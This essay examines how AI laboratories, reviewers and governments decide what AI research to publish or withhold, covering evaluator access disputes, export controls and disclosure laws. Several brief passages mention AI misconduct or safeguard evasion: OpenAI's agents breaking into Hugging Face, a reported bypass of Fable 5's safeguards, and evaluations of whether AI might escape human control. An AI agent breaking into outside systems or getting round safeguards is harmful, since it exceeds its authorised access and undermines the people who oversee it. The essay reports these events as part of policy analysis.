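A better score does not always mean a more accurate model either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can become more accurate and still score worse if its confidence rises too much. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. One is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, and has a log-perplexity of 0.50. The other is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident, and has a worse score of 0.69 because its few mistakes add so much to it. PYMNTS reports the same objection from researchers at Google DeepMind. The objection matters more for comparing two similar models than for the large improvements in OpenAI's table.

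It is also unclear how much of the improvement in mathematics came from better prediction. Mowshowitz points out that many things about AI improve over time, so two can improve together without one causing the other. Equal improvements in the prediction score may also not be equally important. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Pachocki expects that, as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. This makes it difficult to choose a safe score in advance.

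### Concentrated power and faster rivals

Secrecy can leave a few companies with a lot of power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of a small group gaining the power to create human-level AI and determine its values. If outsiders don't know how capable a company's best model is, they can't prepare for it or judge whether the company is handling it responsibly. Governments have the same problem when deciding whether to intervene.

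Publishing scores helps with this, and it reveals much less than publishing a method. OpenAI's graph included an internal model with a better score than GPT-6.2, so outsiders learned that its research was ahead of its publicly named models, but not how to build the internal one. They still have to trust OpenAI's measurements and guess what the model can do.

Rivals also learn from capability findings. OpenAI's scores improved little overall in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A competitor that had moved its money into post-training might conclude from this that pretraining was worth another large investment. The GPT-3 paper seems to have had a similar effect on Google and DeepMind, and OpenAI disclosed much more technical detail then.

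Still, some competition on perplexity was already happening in private. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider, Suleyman told an October staff meeting that Microsoft's new base model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. Microsoft could make the comparison because it had confidential information about OpenAI's models.

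After Pachocki's essay came out, Microsoft published its model's score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman described the model as roughly comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than he had made to his staff. Public scores may give companies another way to compete, but they also make exaggerated claims easier to check.

OpenAI's sacrifice makes most sense if other laboratories follow. Microsoft did so at once, but it was an unusual case because it was a partner with access to OpenAI's test. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. He thought US securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing was due to end. Publishing a new score could also lead investors to ask why the company had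 left it out of its listing documents.

Laboratories could reveal less about their progress to rivals by giving their scores to an independent evaluator, which would announce only whether a model had crossed an agreed limit. But the evaluator would need access to each laboratory's training records, because a laboratory could cheat by leaving its best model out of the report.

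## How laboratories, conferences and reviewers decide what to publish

Even if laboratories agreed on a common limit, each would still decide for itself which findings to publish. This causes a problem even if they all mean well, because several groups often have the same finding and any one of them can make it public.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 groups have made the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them withhold it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

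Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. When a finding is dangerous, the group that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Random errors are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

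One historical example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed others had noticed too, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

A group can correct for the curse without talking to the others by supposing that it is the most optimistic of all the groups that could publish, and asking whether publishing still seems worthwhile. In one version of the model, the groups' estimates of the benefit have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Two groups do best if each publishes only when it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 units, and with four groups the threshold rises to 1. Nobody can measure the value of a real paper this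 precisely, and a group may not know how many others hold the finding, but it should clearly require a larger estimated benefit than it would if no other group could publish.

The 64% figure assumes that the groups make independent errors. Real groups read the same papers and use similar safety tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance that anyone published would be only 5%. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety test they all use is flawed, and that each group errs 32% of the time if it is and 2% of the time if it isn't. Each group's average error rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

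Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose 20 groups each wrongly decide to publish 5% of the time. A majority vote would wrongly publish less than once in a billion decisions if their errors were independent, but 5% of the time, as often as a single group, if they all made the same mistakes.

A useful finding is less likely to stay secret when many groups can each publish it. Even if each of 20 groups independently had a 50% chance of wrongly withholding it, the chance that all of them would is about one in a million. But the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when publication needs everyone's consent. If 20 people can each block a useful paper, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64% chance that it will be blocked. This is a reason not to give every member of a review board a veto.

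Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning, although discussing a dangerous finding may spread it. They can also defer to a majority or to an existing institution while still disagreeing with it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

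The main objection to the principle comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The paper concedes that the historical record may not support its view, a point stressed in a reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. But the paper answers that people may remember the successes better than the failures. It also suggests that scholars used to be too deferential, so the curse may have corrected for excessive caution, whereas modern science rewards being first.

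That last argument fits academic AI researchers, whose careers depend on credit for new results, better than it fits AI companies, which now have strong commercial reasons to withhold their findings. A rule that made everyone more reluctant to publish might therefore prevent some dangerous papers from universities, but also give companies a respectable excuse for secrecy they already wanted.

### What laboratories have written down

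A publication policy has to specify who decides, when, by what test, and how to appeal. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it specifies none of these four things, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld a particular method for safety or for profit.

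OpenAI's newer principles don't mention publishing research. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He called the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to release increasingly capable systems in steps so that society could adapt.

OpenAI has more definite procedures for releasing models than for publishing papers. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A board committee, announced in May 2024, can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. These procedures establish who can stop a product release, but a researcher can spread a capability just by describing a method.

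Anthropic at least stated a test for what to publish. It wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues. Its November 2026 decision to redact a report on its own progress shows that it still reasons this way. The test is hard to pass, since almost any useful technique could speed up a rival.

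The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2018 policy made secrecy the default. If nobody considers whether a particular paper should be an exception, a laboratory that normally publishes can release a dangerous paper, and at one that normally withholds, a harmless and useful paper can stay unpublished. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is a compromise because it delays publication without ruling it out.

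Wasil and colleagues recommend that each laboratory set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with members from its safety and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before the laboratory decided whether to publish a paper or share a model. The laboratory would keep withheld findings in a private repository with time stamps. The time stamps might help researchers prove later that they made a finding first, which would remove one reason to publish early.

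Better internal review would reduce the unilateralist's curse but not remove it. If boards at all 20 laboratories cut each laboratory's chance of wrongly publishing from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 64% to 18%. The remaining risk would probably come mostly from the least careful laboratories. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue that if nine in ten groups building advanced AI are cautious, the tenth may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous system.

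### Norms for the whole field

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to establish common practices in 2021. After two years of meetings, it had found that some researchers thought they weren't responsible for the consequences of their work, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations.

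| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report what a paper contributes and why, its possible consequences, and the computing power it took |
| Researchers | Discuss downstream consequences as a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harmful consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Make engagement with consequences part of peer review |
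| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate process to evaluate papers by risk |

Peer review often comes too late to keep a finding private, since many AI researchers post preprints, blog posts or code before any reviewer sees their work. Reviewing projects earlier is therefore probably the most useful of the six recommendations for preventing misuse. Once a paper is public, a reviewer can still stop a conference from promoting it.

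Partnership on AI also warned that its advice could backfire. Reviews could give people a false sense of security, badly implemented requirements could cause resentment, and caution could restrict legitimate research. Reviewers from different cultures might also disagree about what counts as harm.

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to write a statement about the broader impact of their work. For 2021 it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Both measures make authors think about harm, but even a thoughtful answer doesn't make a dangerous method safer to publish.

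*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a study of ten AI safety papers, suggests that researchers adopt written caveats more readily than outside checks. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding. The study also didn't compare papers from before and after the NeurIPS rules, so it can't show whether those rules changed what people published.

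If researchers are expected to report flaws before publishing them, somebody also has to receive the reports. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, many researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems don't report them because they lack legal protection. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Requiring authors to notify the developer would leave the other affected companies exposed and might put the authors at legal risk.

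### A committee for deciding what to withhold

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, addresses the opposite danger, that researchers will call something hazardous to avoid scrutiny. Navaie wants safety researchers to publish their evidence by default, and worries that an exception for hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity".

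Under the proposal, researchers could choose between four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted people, and delayed release. To withhold anything, they would need approval from a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. A company could replace the external expert with its own safety team if the knowledge was proprietary, but would still need a named outside reviewer if the paper claimed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify deployment or government decisions would require a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

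The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible that is and how much harm it would do;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
- which level of disclosure applies;
- when, or under what condition, someone will reconsider the decision.

Any missing part is by itself a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the names of those who signed. Outsiders can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. Each challenge goes to a new committee in which at least half the members took no part in the original decision.

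Naming the reviewers gives critics someone to question, and the review date makes it harder for a temporary restriction to become permanent by neglect. The log could still cause harm, because an attacker could learn from it what kind of material to look for. Navaie thinks a minimal entry is enough to hold the committee accountable without defeating the restriction. That seems right for most findings, but less so when just knowing that a method exists is dangerous.

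The procedure doesn't include a voting rule, and the choice of rule would affect how often the committee makes mistakes. Suppose each of three members independently misjudges 10% of cases. If one vote were enough to impose a restriction, they would restrict 27% of the material that should be public. If one objection were enough to stop a restriction, they would release 27% of the material that should stay private. Under a majority vote, both error rates would be 2.8%.

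The committee meets only when researchers want to withhold something, so it does little about the unilateralist's curse. A group that wrongly believes its finding is safe can still publish without consulting anyone. The proposal therefore complements the internal boards that Wasil and colleagues recommend, which would examine papers before publication.

The proposal is also untested. Navaie used its scoring system on eight published papers, but this tested only whether people could apply the scores consistently, not whether a committee would make good decisions. A committee at an AI company would find it especially hard to decide whether to publish a detail that was both a trade secret and useful to a reckless competitor.

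### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began inviting outside evaluators to work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter on the terms it thought evaluators needed. More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

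- choose evaluators that are independent and have full editorial control;
- use several of them, with different expertise, and let them report disagreements;
- let them publish their methods, findings and terms of access;
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as the 5th. The two people said the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One described proposals to have staff watch evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently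 progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The table compares the terms the companies described with those in the letter.

| | Who controls the report | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | The evaluator | Remove sensitive information for a limited time |
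| Anthropic, with evaluators it has worked with before | The evaluator, including methods, conclusions and what to publish | Not specified |
| Anthropic, with new evaluators | Shared | Comment on reports and approve them |
| OpenAI | The evaluator, for findings | Redact confidential information; the evaluator can disclose major redactions |

Both companies' accounts and the sources' account can all be true, since the talks changed quickly and involved different evaluators. But Anthropic's terms for newcomers are hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The company's control under such a contract depends on how much information it can call confidential.

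On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information it withholds and report their evidence and conclusions.

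A METR report published on 5 November showed what such an arrangement can achieve, although the work began before Anthropic's new programme. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, an unwelcome finding that Anthropic evidently didn't prevent it from publishing.

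Anthropic removed much of the evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

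The danger he describes is plausible, since the report concerned methods that speed up AI research. But the redaction also protected Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't judge which reason mattered more. Navaie proposes a signed threat model and a date for reconsidering the redaction, which would at least let outsiders see whether Anthropic's argument was specific and whether it still held later.

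Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trusted evaluator's conclusion may not be enough. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they still have to argue about what the evidence means. They can't develop standards if they have to rely on somebody's private judgement. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, similarly asks evaluators to describe their methods in enough detail for readers to assess whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

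OpenAI signed its own agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

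These terms make it harder to hide a redaction, but a company can also keep findings out of a report without redacting anything, by limiting what evaluators see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview, and that another evaluator, Transluce, can study only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

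Evaluators may also soften their own reports. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They told Reuters that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions. But they acknowledged considering the risk that their report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

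*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's own standard for independence can't prevent this kind of pressure, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to please the company. It adds that the Forum's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects that many of the Forum's members share funders and former staff with the industry. These ties don't show that any particular report is biased. METR, for example, takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

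The evaluators' weak bargaining position is probably the harder problem. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they have no uniform rules to rely on. The White House accord doesn't specify how outside reviews should work. A company that dislikes one evaluator's findings can choose another.

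## What governments can keep from being published

An AI company can refuse an evaluator's terms but not a lawful government order. The US government has several ways to stop people from sharing technology, but most work only while the technology is still private. Export law, the broadest of them, explicitly excludes most published information.

### The exclusion for published information

The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and can require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad. Some transfers inside the US also count as exports. For example, if a company in California gives controlled technology to a Brazilian employee who isn't a permanent US resident, this is a "deemed export" to Brazil.

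Unclassified technology and software normally fall outside these rules once published. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an item is published when somebody has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or handing it out at an open conference is enough. Authors can also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend it to become public once accepted.

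Two exceptions stay under control after publication: some encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The government can therefore write a rule for a particular kind of published file, but as of August 2026 this section had none for model weights.

Requiring a licence for something anyone can download would burden honest exporters and stop almost nobody from getting it. But excluding published material also lets a developer end the government's power to require a licence by posting its model's weights online without permission.

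A more cautious publisher leaves the government with more control. Under tiered access, applicants usually have to promise not to pass on the sensitive data, so it doesn't count as published. Foreign applicants won't necessarily need a licence, because most things covered by the regulations can go to most countries without one. But the government could require one later, which it couldn't usefully do for the open part of the same paper.

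The exclusion doesn't release researchers from other agreements they have made. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of an Energy Department grant that requires clearance before publication. A researcher who published without clearance would not break the export rules but could face penalties under other laws. Such terms give the government some control over the publication of research it funds, but private companies fund most of the work on leading AI models.

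### Export controls on closed weights

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put model weights on the export control list. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would normally refuse unless the weights were going to one of 18 favoured destinations, such as Japan or the United Kingdom. It reasoned that a single leak could spread the weights around the world.

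The rule did not cover weights that met the definition of "published". A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one hospital in Brazil, and probably wouldn't have got it, but it could have posted the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese army, without one.

BIS did this because it knew of no open-weight model trained with that much computing power, and because it thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. For example, small research groups use open weights to study safety, and small companies use them to build translation tools.

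The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. A foreign company could therefore have ended US controls on an American model by releasing the weights of a more powerful one. Given Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, controls on any one model's weights might have lasted only about four months.

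BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was abandoning the rule. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS had decided not to enforce the rule, and that the formal repeal came in November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips.

The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 processors. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service.

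A company affected by the chip rule can still read published methods, but it may struggle to get the computers needed to use them. Lack of computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, so chip controls may delay some rivals more than secrecy about methods would. Chip controls do much less to stop people from running models whose weights are already public.

### Nuclear designs and patent applications

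The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment they exist, even if a private person worked them out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If an AI model derived a weapon design from public physics, the design would arguably be secret as soon as it appeared on the user's screen.

The Act covers little else in AI because it deals with nuclear weapons and nuclear material. It doesn't apply to AI assistance with hacking or biology, or to general training methods. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have trouble defining what must stay secret, because a training method that helps a model attack software probably also helps it write ordinary programs. Few people have an innocent use for the design of a hydrogen bomb.

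The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if disclosure might harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can't get the patent in the meantime but can claim compensation. In 1978 the government imposed such an order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted the order within months, after he and his university protested.

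A secrecy order can cover an AI method only if somebody tries to patent it. A laboratory that keeps its method a trade secret doesn't file a patent application, and neither does a researcher who only posts a preprint.

### The *Progressive* and Bernstein cases

A US government that wants to stop a publication also has to overcome the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the state stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

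In March 1979 the US government did persuade a judge to block publication. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified reading and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. Such a country would be in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone.

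The ban lasted about six months. Other people had been collecting the same information, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of it. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. Everyone who followed the case also learned that the article was worth reading, which is an attention hazard.

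In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials classified his work as a munition that needed an export licence. They later accepted that he could publish the paper, but not the program. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

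The ruling carries less legal weight than its reputation suggests. The full court withdrew it to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the rehearing never produced a decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that protection doesn't stop the government from regulating what a program does when somebody runs it.

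Courts might treat model weights differently from source code. The Bernstein panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. A description of how to train a model would have much stronger protection, since it is ordinary scientific writing.

The table shows how far each power would extend in AI.

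| Power | What it could cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapon designs in a paper, a dataset or a model's output | Training methods, hacking and biology |
| Patent secrecy order | A method in a US patent application | A method nobody tries to patent |
| Court order against publication | A particular paper that would cause grave harm | Papers already public, and authors the government doesn't know about |
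| Conditions on government grants | Research the government pays for | Privately funded research |
| Export controls | Closed weights, unpublished methods and perhaps hosted access | Nearly everything published |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The question of whether export controls cover hosted access became urgent in June 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a more limited group. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

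On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either version, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both versions for everyone.

According to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could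 also find. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep items from military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people unconnected to those agencies, such as a Canadian accountant.

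The main legal dispute is whether using a model on someone else's server is an export, since the user never receives the weights. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it didn't have that power yet.

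The government's best reply is probably that foreign customers could use their access to distill the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export, even though engineers can work back from the program to something like its source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. This might justify blocking those answers, but it is harder to use against every answer the model gives.

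The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This seems doubtful for Mythos 5, which was never open to the public, and Anthropic hadn't published either version's weights. But the argument is a problem for the government, because if letting one person use Fable 5 releases the technology, letting the whole public use it looks rather like publishing it. The government could answer that Anthropic's terms restricted what users could do with the model, so it was never available without restrictions.

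Anthropic chose to cooperate, so no court had to settle this in its case, though one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued on 23 June. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

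The controls lasted 18 days, and they worked immediately because Anthropic still held the weights. If it had published the weights, an order to Anthropic would not have stopped people with copies. When a developer keeps the power to switch a model off, the government can order it to do so.

### The hold on GPT-5.6

Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, with a general release perhaps a couple of weeks later. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy reportedly made the decision because they were worried about hacking.

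None of these reports names a law that required OpenAI to wait. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releases. Mayer Brown quotes a developer, apparently OpenAI, calling its limited release a "short-term step" taken at the government's request. That request came two weeks after another company had to shut down its best models, so it is hard to call it voluntary. Hashim calls the result a de facto licensing regime. He thinks the government was right to act but criticises it for having no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

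Both measures restricted access to models but did not stop anyone from publishing a training technique or a test result. Rivals could still learn from what the two companies had already disclosed.

### What developers have to disclose

Governments also require AI companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with over 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

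| | What the public gets | What officials get | What developers can leave out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic risks | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
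| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Similar material |
| EU code | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to reduce serious risks | The fuller framework and reports; first incident reports within two to 15 days | Commercially sensitive details, and anything that would weaken safeguards |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its weights, its code or a usable training recipe. EU regulators can ask how a company trained a model, but the public doesn't get the answer. The laws mostly require companies to disclose claims about risk and some of the evidence for them, which help competitors relatively little.

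The exception for trade secrets is broad. A company could justify redacting a report under SB 53 on commercial grounds, as Anthropic did with METR's report. But California requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An official who later investigates an accident could compare the full version with the published one.

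SB 53 also covers some risks of models that a company never releases. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries don't have to be made public, so they help the state prepare but do little for independent researchers.

Mandatory disclosure can raise free speech problems too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Requirements to report test results and accidents are probably easier to defend because those reports are more factual.

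### Verifying a ban on research

A government that thought AI research itself was too dangerous would have to go much further than any of these laws. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at how countries could check that others were obeying a research ban. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 possible methods of checking but leaves open which research the agreement would forbid.

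One of the 28 is review before publication. AI companies and other organisations likely to do forbidden research would send their results to an inspection body, perhaps with software doing the first check. This could stop a law-abiding company from publishing something by mistake, but it would not affect a secret government project, which would not submit its papers.

Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 processors provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world. November's chip rule would miss them because its threshold is about 760 H100s.

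Larger experiments are easier to find. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more computing power to tell which ones are useful. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code for training runs on large known clusters. A team that had secretly made a forbidden discovery would then have trouble using it on those clusters, although it could still use it in a data centre the inspectors didn't know about.

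Scher would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. A US programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10-30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme might work for AI while research still needs many people, any of whom could report it. Scher expects AI systems to eventually do much of this research, which would leave fewer people to report it.

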